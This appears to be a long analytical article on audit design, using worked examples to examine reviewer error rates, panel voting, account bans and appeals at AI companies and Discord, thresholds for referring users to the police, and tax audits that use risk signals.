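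Finding the inaccurate reviewers takes many test cases. Examiners in the 2011 test saw an average of 33 non-matching pairs each. At the 95% confidence level, a reviewer who makes no mistakes on 33 compliant cases could still have an e of almost 9%, and ruling out an e above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. Estimating d is easier, but 100 known violations still leave a margin of about nine percentage points either way. In the company's case, a drop in d from 70% to 60%, only slightly more than that margin, was enough to undo deterrence.

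### Hiding the test

The examiners in both fingerprint studies knew they were being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to avoid this since 2015 by mixing mock firearms cases into its routine work. Undark reports that an examiner who spots a mock case gets a gift card, while one who wrongly suspects a real case pays the laboratory's director a dollar. Three of the 11 examiners recognised mock samples, one of them because the gun smelled too old.

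The psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues analysed the Houston data and found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. Other researchers dispute the finding, the sample comes from one small group, and the journal that published the analysis is investigating concerns about it. If the effect is real, open tests make d look too low. They probably make e look too low as well, because an examiner who calls a test inconclusive cannot make a false match.

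Hidden tests should be easier for a company that reviews accounts, because it does not have to fabricate physical evidence such as a bullet. Ulery and colleagues note that fully electronic casework could let test material enter the normal queue. Staff could run some accounts that simulate fraud and others that behave unusually but legitimately. Both would go through the monitor and the case-handling software before reaching a reviewer.

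Sending test cases through the software matters because the software can cause errors that reviewers have no chance to correct. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes a blind test in which examiners searched a database for the source of each print. They made no false identifications, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. They missed the right candidate only twice when the search returned it, so nearly all the misses occurred because the software never showed it to them. Similarly, a fraud reviewer who sees only an extract from a customer's record will miss violations that would be obvious in the full record.

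All these tests involved fingerprints or firearms. None measured how accurately people review AI transcripts or cases of AI misuse, so the error rates in the calculations below are assumptions that a company would have to replace with its own measurements.

### What a panel costs and saves

If reviewers convicted only 0.2% of compliant customers, a panel would have few wrongful convictions to prevent. But deciding whether a customer meant to commit fraud may be harder than comparing prints. Suppose each reviewer still detects 70% of violators but convicts 10% of the compliant customers they examine, instead of the 2% assumed earlier.

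A panel of three using majority rule convicts when at least two reviewers vote to convict. If each reviewer votes to convict independently with probability p, the panel convicts with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This gives the panel a detection rate of 0.784 and a false-conviction rate of 0.028, both better than a single reviewer's. The table compares voting rules for the company's 10,000 customers, with t = 0.8, f = 0.05 and g/S = 0.25. In each row the company audits just enough flagged accounts to satisfy the deterrence condition.

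| Rule | d | e | Accounts audited | Reviews | Wrongful convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Majority of three | 0.784 | 0.028 | 200 | 599 | 5.6 |
| Majority of five | 0.837 | 0.009 | 187 | 934 | 1.6 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.343 | 0.001 | 456 | 1,367 | 0.5 |

Majority voting by three reviewers takes about 2.7 times as much expert time as a single reviewer, rather than three times, because better detection lets the company audit fewer accounts. It cuts wrongful convictions to about a quarter. The extra 374 reviews prevent about 17 wrongful convictions, so the panel is worthwhile if the harm to society from a wrongful conviction exceeds about 22 times the cost of a review (w > 22c). Going from three reviewers to five is worthwhile only if w exceeds about 84c. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrongful convictions, but it lets so many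 violators go that the company has to audit 91% of flags.

A panel is worth far more when the penalty is small relative to the gain. At g/S = 0.6, a company with single reviewers would have to audit all 10,000 accounts and would wrongly close 1,000 of them. If a majority of three reviewers decides each case, auditing 96% of flagged accounts is enough. That leads to about 13 wrongful closures and takes 1,438 reviews, so the panel saves money even if wrongful closures cost nothing.

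### Review in stages

The company does not need every panel member to examine every account. Under majority rule, a third reviewer is needed only if the first two disagree. Under unanimity, one clearance decides the case. When everyone complies, the first reviewer clears 90% of audited accounts.

| Rule, with reviews only as needed | Accounts audited | Reviews | Wrongful convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
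| Majority of three | 200 | 435 | 5.6 |
| Two must agree to convict | 319 | 351 | 3.2 |
| Three must agree to convict | 456 | 506 | 0.5 |

Asking a second reviewer to confirm each conviction takes fewer reviews than a majority vote of three reviewers and produces fewer wrongful convictions. It is better than using a single reviewer once w exceeds about 6.5c. An appeal works similarly, except that the convicted party has to ask for it.

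The savings depend on nearly everyone complying, because only convictions trigger the extra reviews. Requiring two reviewers to agree also lowers d to 0.49, which limits how much flags can deter violations. Auditing every flag then deters violations only up to a g/S of 0.39, compared with 0.63 for a majority of three. Requiring agreement therefore suits a company whose penalty is several times the gain.

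A second reviewer who sees only convictions knows what the first one decided. Ulery and colleagues recommend blind verification, in which examiners check a mix of conclusions without knowing which one they are verifying. The company could add one cleared account to the second reviewer's queue for each of the 32 convictions, which would raise the total from 351 reviews to 383.

### Errors that reviewers share

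These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. The fingerprint tests support this assumption for false identifications. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair of prints in the 2011 test, yet no two made the same false identification, and none was repeated in the follow-up. A blind second examiner would probably have caught nearly all of these errors.

Wrongful exclusions were less independent. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they saw, including those with unusable prints. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues put the figure at 0.85%, which is higher because distorted prints misled many examiners. If one examiner had wrongly excluded a pair, a second would do so about 16% of the time. Hicklin and colleagues similarly found that 15% of wrongful exclusions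 were reproduced. A second opinion still catches most of these mistakes, though fewer than it would if the errors were independent.

Examiners can also agree on a false match, so a panel's agreement doesn't rule out error. Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which three trained examiners matched cartridge cases whose basic characteristics differed, an error that no competent examiner should make.

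Suppose half of the reviewers' false convictions come from compliant accounts that any reviewer would convict, such as that of a security researcher whose legitimate work looks exactly like an attack, and that these make up 5% of compliant accounts. A majority of three would then convict 5.8% of the compliant customers it examined, instead of 2.8%, and would be worthwhile only if w exceeded about 34c. For a second reviewer who confirms convictions, the threshold would rise from 6.5c to about 23c. No panel of any size could bring e below 5%. To go lower, the company would need different evidence, which it could get by asking customers to explain their work before it closes their accounts.

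### Voting with the other reviewers in mind

Reviewers may also stop voting according to what they found. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses jurors who think about when their vote matters. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who reasons from that situation may vote to convict despite personal doubts, since the others must have seen evidence of guilt.

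This temptation can be strong at the company. In the earlier case, 14% of flagged accounts belong to violators, and a reviewer who examines one and finds no violation should put the chance of one at about 5%. If two colleagues have voted to convict after independent examinations, the chance rises to 73%. A reviewer whose vote matters only in that situation therefore has a reason to convict.

If all three reason this way, each vote to convict becomes weaker evidence, so they cannot all ignore their own findings. If they consider both kinds of error equally bad, then in equilibrium a reviewer who finds no violation votes to convict about 8% of the time, which raises the unanimous panel's false-conviction rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. With 12 reviewers, that rate would be 1.1%, and the panel would convict only 27% of violators. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that wrongful convictions can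 increase with the size of a unanimous jury. In their model, errors under other voting rules approach zero as the jury grows.

With three reviewers, however, unanimity still produces fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, under which the rate is 2.8% and honest voting remains an equilibrium in this example. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found a similar result in laboratory groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict against their own information, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups still convicted fewer innocent parties than under majority rule.

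*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) objects that the theory leaves out mistrials and communication between jurors. If a split jury leads to a new trial, one vote to acquit does not necessarily free the defendant, and one vote to convict can prevent an acquittal that everyone else supports. Honest voting can then be an equilibrium, and when it is, unanimity minimises the probability of error, according to the 1997 working paper. It is less clear how much jurors gain from talking. Feddersen told Chen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

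An audit body has more control over its reviewers than a court has over jurors. It can collect votes separately and judge each reviewer by their accuracy on cases where the answer is known, so reviewers gain nothing by basing their votes on what colleagues probably found.

### False convictions and the incentive to comply

The main reason to prevent wrongful convictions is the harm they do, but they can also weaken deterrence. A customer who expects to be penalised even when innocent has less to gain by complying. Png (1986) and Kaplow and Shavell (1994) developed this argument for courts. The deterrent effect of a random audit is d − e, so one extra percentage point of false convictions weakens deterrence as much as a one-point drop in detection.

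A good monitor greatly reduces this damage. When the company audits only flags, the deterrent effect is dt − ef, in which e has one sixteenth the weight of d. If e doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the deterrent effect of random audits would fall by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5, while the effect of auditing flags would fall by less than 1%, from 0.555 to 0.550.

People may care more about wrongful convictions than this calculation suggests. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from each other under different probabilities of judicial error. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, but convicting the innocent weakened it more than acquitting the guilty. Risk aversion or a particular dislike of unjust punishment could explain the difference. A company whose customers react the same way would need a higher audit rate or a lower e than the deterrence condition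 implies.

### Reviewers who work less when the tools improve

The detection rate also depends on how hard reviewers look. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models a manager who may commit fraud and an auditor who decides how hard to look for it. An AI tool examines the accounts and classifies the firm's internal controls as strong or weak, with some errors. Strong controls make fraud less worthwhile for the manager, so the auditor looks harder when the tool classifies the controls as weak.

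The auditor in this model spends less effort on average than an auditor with no tool, and managers commit fraud less often. But fraud that occurs is more likely to escape detection. The lower fraud rate and the lower detection rate cancel out, so the probability that a firm commits fraud and gets away with it stays the same.

This happens because the auditor adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves in expected damage from missed fraud. The stopping point depends on the cost of effort, its effectiveness and the damage the auditor suffers from a miss, but not on the tool's accuracy. The result resembles Tsebelis's finding that penalties do not affect the violation rate when the police cannot commit to a level of patrolling.

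The auditor also might not set up the tool to prevent as much fraud as possible. In a numerical example, the setting that minimises the auditor's effort costs lowers them by about 3%, but leads to fraud in 34.0% of cases, compared with 33.9% under the setting that prevents the most fraud. The conflict of interest is small in this example, but it would matter more if the settings differed more in how much fraud they prevented. The working paper is preliminary, and it assumes that the auditor never accuses an honest manager and that firms cannot manipulate the data to mislead the tool.

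A better monitor could lower d if reviewers come to rely on it, so the company should measure d again after any major change to its tools. Hidden test cases also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. When deterrence works, every flag on a real account is false, and a reviewer who knows this could clear every account without reading it. Adding 25 simulated violations each period to the 225 accounts that a single reviewer audits would increase the work by about 11%. The company would know when a reviewer missed one, and after four periods it would have 100 cases from which to estimate d.

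## Account bans at AI companies

The company in the worked example knew how often its monitor and its reviewers were wrong, but real AI companies publish much less. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT, both describe a sequence of automated flags, reviews, bans and appeals. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses.

### From classifier to ban

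Both companies use software to make the first selection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, prompted or trained to recognise a specific kind of violation during a conversation. Other software compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, is visible only across many conversations, so another system summarises an account's interactions and looks for patterns in the summaries.

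Anthropic can respond to a flag without banning the user. It can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, stop the answer entirely, or warn the user before closing the account. An unnecessary refusal wastes a few minutes of a compliant customer's time, while a wrongful ban can cut them off from a tool they depend on. The company can therefore tolerate many more false flags when it steers an answer than when it closes an account.

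| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated | Automated, plus reports from users |
| Review of flags | People review some cases; share not disclosed | Trained staff; share of flags reviewed not disclosed |
| Warning | Not disclosed who or what decides | Automated, based on the account's record |
| Ban | Share decided without a person not disclosed | Software can close an account after repeated violations |
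| Appeal | Safeguards team can investigate; method not disclosed | A person reviews it |

OpenAI gives the fuller account of human review. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained OpenAI staff assess a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, software records each account's violations, which typically come from manual review, then sends warnings and can close the account if the misuse continues. On its general enforcement page, OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

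Anthropic's process is harder to reconstruct. Its older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, says that rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while people decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. Anthropic did not publish the results of those audits. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, but Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says only that the Safeguards team "can further investigate". Anthropic has not disclosed whether a person reads every appeal.

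### Eleven million bans in six months

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), a page of enforcement statistics. An earlier edition of the page lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and *Transparency Hub* (2025) lists 690,000 for the first half. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024.

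| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

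In the latest period, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, while banned users appealed about as often as before. A larger share of the bans may have been wrongful. But appeal decisions may also have become more careful or more lenient, or Anthropic may have started to ban more accounts for reasons that are easy to disprove. Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, breaches of its terms, and sign-ups from countries where it does not offer Claude, but it does not break the total down by reason.

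The total also counts accounts rather than people. Someone who opens 1,000 fake accounts adds 1,000 bans and probably files no appeals. If many of the ten million additional bans were for fake accounts like these, they would lower the ratio of overturned bans to all bans without making ordinary customers any less likely to be wrongly banned.

Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day. Reviewing each ban for five minutes would require roughly 1,000 full-time staff, so software probably decided many of them alone. In those cases, the company acts on the flag without auditing it. An expert first reviews the case on appeal, if at all, so banned users determine which cases are reviewed by choosing whether to appeal.

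### How many of the bans were wrongful

Neither the 10.6% nor the 0.37% is the share of bans that were wrongful. To estimate that share, we need the proportion of wrongly banned users who appealed and the proportion of those appeals in which the review recognised the mistake. If we assume for now that Anthropic reinstated no violators, the number of wrongful bans is 42,000 divided by the product of those two proportions.

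| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans if every such appeal succeeds | Wrongful bans if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 (0.37%) | 84,000 (0.74%) |
| 50% | 84,000 (0.74%) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million (10.6%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

In the last row, wrongly banned users appeal no more often than other banned users. That is probably too pessimistic, because they have a better case than violators and more reason to appeal than someone running 1,000 fake accounts. But some of them will open another account or switch to a competitor rather than wait for an answer, so the first row is probably too optimistic.

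The number of wrongful bans could be below 42,000, because some violators may also win their appeals. If every wrongly banned user who appealed won, and 5% of the violators who appealed did too, about 19,000 of the 42,000 reinstated accounts would belong to violators.

The false-conviction rate e is a different quantity because it depends on how many compliant accounts Anthropic examined. If 1% of the bans, or 114,000 accounts, were wrongful, e would be 10% if Anthropic had examined 1.14 million compliant accounts and 1% if it had examined 11.4 million. The published figures do not include the accounts that Anthropic examined and cleared.

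Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, could fill some of these gaps but so far have not. In OpenAI's report for 2024, the section "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" describes how experts check the reviewers' work and reports that a classifier improved by 42% on an internal test, but it gives no error rate for bans. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also gives no error rates. Anthropic's figures are in separate templates, which cover only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The European Commission may be able to learn more about OpenAI because it has designated ChatGPT for extra obligations that come with investigative powers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*.

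Independent appeals check the company's own judgement, but they have the same selection problem. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that hears disputes about social media platforms, had made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, and over three-quarters went against the platform (*Transparency Report*, 2025). Users chose which disputes to bring, so this figure doesn't show that three-quarters of all the platforms' decisions were wrong.

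Re-reviewing randomly chosen bans would avoid this problem, because the sample would include people who never appealed. If about 1% of bans are wrongful, a sample of 1,500 would measure the share to within half a percentage point at the 95% confidence level. A sample of that size is less than 0.4% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in six months. As in any blind second review, the company should mix in cleared accounts and cases of known status. It should also publish separate results for misuse, location and fake accounts, because a very low error rate on millions of fake accounts could otherwise hide a high one on real customers.

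### When one fault bans thousands

Random re-review can miss a fault that affects a few thousand accounts for a short time. The chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 users between May and early July 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026). If those bans had been among Anthropic's 11.4 million, a random sample of 1,500 would have contained about one of them.

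Discord's software flags uploaded images that look similar to known harmful material. It flagged chessboards, game textures and screenshots of video game inventories. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reports an apology from Discord's chief technology officer, who said that about 200 of the bans, all from one weekend, were for images with grids and the other 8,000 or so were for other harmless pictures.

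Discord expects similarity matching to produce false flags, which should do little damage because its system is supposed to block only further uploads while a member of staff reviews the image. According to the summary of Discord's explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585*, a bug turned this temporary restriction into a ban and kept accounts banned after staff had cleared them. Discord said it had reinstated everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* noted that other users had attached a correction to that statement on X.

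If Discord's explanation is right, the wrongful penalties came from software that carried out reviewers' decisions incorrectly, so a panel of three would not have prevented them. A test of the reviewers' judgement alone would have found a low e while thousands of compliant users remained locked out.

The remedy is also cheaper than a panel. A company can compare its lists of cleared and banned accounts every day and treat any overlap as a fault. It can also check whether its hidden test accounts can still log in after reviewers clear them. If bans for one kind of image suddenly rise, the company should pause further bans of that kind until someone has looked at a sample. Handling appeals one by one would restore the affected accounts but could leave the bug in place.

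### The threshold for a ban and the threshold for a police referral

An AI company's review can also lead to a police report, which calls for a different standard of evidence. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months before the attack. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026), the company's software had detected the account, and staff then considered whether it had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. They did not refer it to the police because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning.

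After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat violators had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company had in recent months made its referral criteria more flexible, to allow for users who pose a risk but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

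A higher audit rate would not have changed the outcome for the first account, because the monitor flagged it and reviewers found a violation. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next. To ban the user, it needed enough evidence to conclude that they had broken its rules. To call the police, it needed considerably more, enough to conclude that an attack was likely, because a company can reverse a wrongful ban on appeal but cannot undo a police visit.

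The argument over the second threshold is about how many harmless people a looser standard would expose to the police. Suppose that a company has banned 10,000 accounts for violent content and that ten of the holders will attack someone. Under strict criteria, the company refers three of the ten to the police, along with 20 of the other holders. Looser criteria raise those numbers to seven and 500, so the police hear about four more attackers and 480 more people who would have hurt nobody. If the police can prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about, the looser criteria prevent one more attack and add 480 needless referrals. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or much worse.

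Supporters of a lower threshold for referring users to the police can point out that a mass shooting may kill many people, while most referrals might end with a short conversation. People who plan violence also have little reason to tell a chatbot where and when. A banned user can still act, and the company can no longer monitor them. The police, unlike the company, can check for weapons or earlier threats.

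However, users discuss violence with ChatGPT for many legitimate reasons, including fiction, history and fear of something in the news. A referral to the police discloses private conversations, and a visit from armed officers can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect to be reported, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts to ChatGPT, which might have directed them to help. The police also have limited time, so hundreds of weak referrals could delay their response to a strong one. Learning afterwards that one account belonged to a killer does not show how many similar accounts belonged to people who did nothing violent.

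The headline statistics in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* include 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not the number of accounts banned for violence or referred to the police. With those figures, and some follow-up from the police, an outsider could estimate the cost of each additional useful referral.

A company can lower the threshold for closer review before it lowers the threshold for referral to the police. In April 2026, OpenAI described a review stage in which it investigates a limited number of serious cases in more depth, assesses the risk using structured criteria, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Sending more cases to this stage takes expert time and reduces users' privacy somewhat, but does not itself involve the police. A lower referral threshold is easiest to justify for accounts that still look dangerous after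 this review, even if the user never named a target.

### Bans that users can escape

The shooter's second account also shows a weakness of bans as a penalty. The penalty S is what the user actually loses, so if a new account costs $20 and takes a few minutes to open, S is about $20, even if the company calls the ban permanent. In the worked example, no audit rate met the deterrence condition when S was less than about 1.5 times the gain. Anyone who could make more than about $14 from misusing an account would therefore carry on, even if reviewers examined every account.

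Such a ban can still work by cutting a scheme short. The earlier calculation assumed that violators keep their whole gain when caught, but many schemes earn money gradually. Suppose a fraudster earns $10 a day from an account that costs $20 to replace. The fraud is profitable only if accounts last longer than two days on average, so the company has to ban at least half of the fraudster's accounts each day. If the monitor flags 80% of them daily and reviewers recognise 70% of those they examine, the company must audit about 89% of flags every day.

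If the company raised the cost of a new account to $200, an account would have to last 20 days to pay for itself, and auditing 9% of flags each day would make the fraud unprofitable. If it cannot make new accounts expensive, it has to detect misuse quickly.

Some violators gain too much for either approach to stop them completely. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to improve their own models. A developer that saves months of research this way can afford to replace many accounts, so bans limit how much it collects before it has to open new ones.

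A ban can also penalise the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, which let software use an AI model on the owner's account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account in such a case would penalise its owner, and the thieves would only have to find another key. The company should instead cancel the key and let the owner keep the account.

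Established customers may have built a business on their account, so the threat of a ban gives them a strong reason to comply, and a wrongful ban hurts them badly. A ban is therefore severe for the customers least likely to need deterring, but mild for professional fraudsters, who expect to discard their accounts.

Identity checks can narrow this difference by making it harder to return under another name. Anthropic has reportedly begun to require verification, including government-issued ID, for accounts it flags as suspicious, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. At the false-flag rate in the worked example, a company with this policy would ask 5% of compliant customers for ID instead of all of them. Those customers would give up some privacy but keep their accounts if they passed. A fraudster would need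 a new identity for each flagged account, which raises S, but only as far as the price of a stolen or borrowed identity.

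## Tax audits that use risk scores

Tax authorities had to choose which cases to audit long before AI companies did, and economists have modelled the choice since the 1970s. The US tax authority also audits a random sample of returns, which gives researchers the evidence about missed violations that Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish.

### Why honest low earners bear the audits

The theory began with Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification. In that model, one party knows its earnings, and another party with a claim on part of them can verify the amount only by paying for an audit. Reinganum and Wilde (1985) and Border and Sobel (1987) applied the idea to income tax. In their models, the tax authority announces its audit rule before people file their returns and keeps to it. Its audits are always accurate, so d is 1 and e is 0.

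Suppose a town has 600 low earners, who each owe €2,000 in tax, and 400 high earners, who each owe €20,000. A high earner who claims to be a low earner saves €18,000. If an audit exposes the lie, they pay the missing €18,000 plus a fine of the same size. The €18,000 gain is half the €36,000 penalty (g/S = 0.5), so lying has no expected profit once the authority audits half of all low reports. It doesn't need to audit high reports, because nobody gains by overstating their income.

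When this policy works, every high earner tells the truth, so all 600 low reports come from honest low earners, and they receive all 300 audits. The flag in this example is a low report. Every evader triggers it, but so do 60% of compliant taxpayers, so it is a much weaker flag than the one in the company's case.

*Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) summarises the early models with many income levels. In these models, the tax authority should audit every report below a cutoff and none above it, and everyone who earns more than the cutoff pays the same amount. For example, an authority might have 1,000 taxpayers with incomes spread evenly between zero and €100,000, a tax rate of 20%, and audits that cost €5,000 each. Anyone who earns more than the cutoff reports exactly the cutoff, because it is the lowest figure that avoids an audit. Raising the cutoff by €1,000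 brings in another €200 from each person above it but requires ten more audits, which cost €50,000. The increase is worthwhile as long as more than 250 people earn more than the cutoff, so the authority sets it at €75,000.

Under audit rules that maximise revenue, someone who earns €75,000 can pay 20% of their income in tax while someone who earns €100,000 pays only 15%. Economists call this regressive bias. People on lower incomes are audited and pay in full, while the richest are never audited and pay a smaller share.

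If the authority can fine evaders, it does not need to audit every report below the cutoff. Border and Sobel, and separately Mookherjee and Png (1989), showed that random audits can secure honest reports at a lower cost. Mookherjee and Png assume that taxpayers dislike risk and find that the authority should reward those who tell the truth. Border and Sobel instead assume that taxpayers are indifferent to risk, and in their model the poorest get no reward.

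With benefits, people gain by claiming too much rather than by reporting too little income, so larger claims need more audits. Das and colleagues derive a separate audit rate for each size of claim, equal to the payment claimed minus the highest expected payoff that the authority will allow a liar, all divided by the penalty. If the payments are 1, 2 and 3, the penalty is 4 and a liar's expected payoff may be no more than 1, the authority has to audit a quarter of the claims for 2 and half of the claims for 3. Among honest claimants, those with the largest entitlements are then the most likely to be audited.

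### What a second source of information adds

In practice, tax authorities know more about taxpayers than tax returns show. *Auditing with Signals* (Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo, 2000) models an authority that sees each return and a free signal correlated with the taxpayer's true income. The authority commits to an audit rule that uses both. The main result is that the signal can turn the regressive bias into a progressive one.

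Extending the cutoff example shows how this can happen. Suppose the authority can tell from property records which 500 of the 1,000 taxpayers earn more than €50,000, but doesn't know anyone's exact income. It can now set a separate cutoff for each half, and the best cutoffs are €25,000 for the lower earners and €75,000 for the higher earners.

| | Lower-earning half | Higher-earning half |
|---|---|---|
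| Average tax rate, returns only | 20% | 18.3% |
| Average tax rate, returns and signal | 15% | 18.3% |
| Share audited, returns only | 100% | 50% |
| Share audited, returns and signal | 50% | 50% |

Without the signal, auditing people who report €30,000 is worthwhile mainly because it stops everyone who earns more from reporting €30,000. The same audits protect much less tax once the signal prevents the higher-earning half from claiming such low incomes. The authority gives up €625,000 in tax from the lower-earning half but saves €1.25 million on audits. Some of the bias remains, because the highest earners within each half still pay the lowest rate.

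*A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) reports a laboratory test of this idea with 200 participants, mostly students, in Brno, Czech Republic. In each of 30 rounds, participants received a random income of up to 200 koruna and decided how much to declare. They paid 60% tax on declared income and, if audited, lost all undeclared income. All three versions of the game had an expected audit rate of 40%. In the first, everyone faced the same chance of an audit. At these tax and penalty rates, declaring income is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 60%, so in theory people should declare nothing.

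In the second version, people who declared less than the others in their group of five were more likely to be audited. In the third, the chance of an audit rose with how much more they hid than the others. The predicted average declarations were 50 koruna in the second version and 60 in the third, out of an average income of 100. Compliance rose in the second version and further in the third, as predicted. Poorer participants faced more audits than richer ones in the second version and fewer in the third. Only the third clearly raised revenue and reduced inequality. However, the third version calculated audit chances from the true amount each person had hidden and used random selection to represent an imperfect signal, so an authority with a biased signal should expect smaller gains.

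A noisy signal can still make many audits unnecessary if taxpayers do not know their own result. In the town with two income levels, suppose the authority uses bank and employer records to flag 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners as probably rich. It can then audit 62.5% of the flagged taxpayers who report a low income and none of the unflagged ones. A high earner who lies still faces the required 50% chance of an audit, but the number of audits falls from 300 to 75.

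The saving disappears if people know whether they carry a mark, perhaps because it depends on the size of their house. High earners in small houses could then lie safely. To deter everyone, the authority would have to audit half of the low reports in both groups, which again takes 300 audits. The 60 audits of people in large houses protect €5.76 million, while the 240 of people in small houses protect only €1.44 million. An authority with few auditors would therefore probably audit only the large houses and accept some evasion.

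Signals may also cost money. If the authority in the town must buy each taxpayer's record before seeing the returns, it could buy all 1,000 records and audit 62.5% of the marked low reports. It could deter evasion equally well by buying records for 625 people chosen at random and auditing every marked low report among them, which takes the same 75 audits but 375 fewer records. This second policy costs less than auditing without a signal if a record costs less than 36% of what an audit costs. If the authority can wait for the returns and buy records only for people who report a low income, it needs 375 records, and the limit rises to 60%.

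Menichini and Simmons find a similar pattern for an investor who finances a project and can pay for a forecast of its revenue, such as a credit rating. If the forecast is cheap enough, the investor should use it and audit a report of low revenue only when the forecast was good. The investor then no longer chooses what to audit at random, but may decide at random whether to buy the forecast. If forecasts are free, many combinations of random forecasts and random audits work equally well. In this model, unlike in the town, both parties see the forecast.

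The investor should normally sign the contract before buying a forecast. Buying the forecast first can be better if a bad one would mean the project is unprofitable, because the investor can then refuse to finance it. A company that vets some customers before opening their accounts makes a similar choice.

### Why the US tax authority audits at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps most of its selection methods secret so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their chances of an audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) had access to IRS data and describe the public parts of these methods in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Some audit programmes rank returns by the total tax they are likely to understate, and an examiner then decides which items on a selected return to question. Other programmes look for one kind of error.

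The IRS's main audit programme for people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, uses software called the Dependent Database. The software compares returns with custody, birth and prison records, applies rules and risk scores, and selects returns for audit without a human examiner. The IRS conducts most of these audits by post and generally refuses the credit if the claimant does not reply in time. An eligible parent who misses the letter or cannot find the right documents can therefore lose the credit even though no reviewer misjudged any evidence.

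The IRS carried out about 780,000 of these and other targeted audits for the 2014 tax year, covering 0.53% of returns. Its National Research Program also audits around 14,000 randomly selected returns a year, sampling some types of return more heavily than others. Examiners check these returns almost line by line.

Random audits are needed because audits of flagged returns alone cannot show what the score misses. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 575 of 10,000 cases and misses 20 violators. If a new method of fraud added 200 violators whom the monitor did not flag, audits of the 575 flagged cases would give the same results as before. But in a random sample of 500 unflagged cases, reviewers who recognised every violation would find about 12 violators instead of one. A company that retrained its monitor only on audited flags would give it no examples of the new method.

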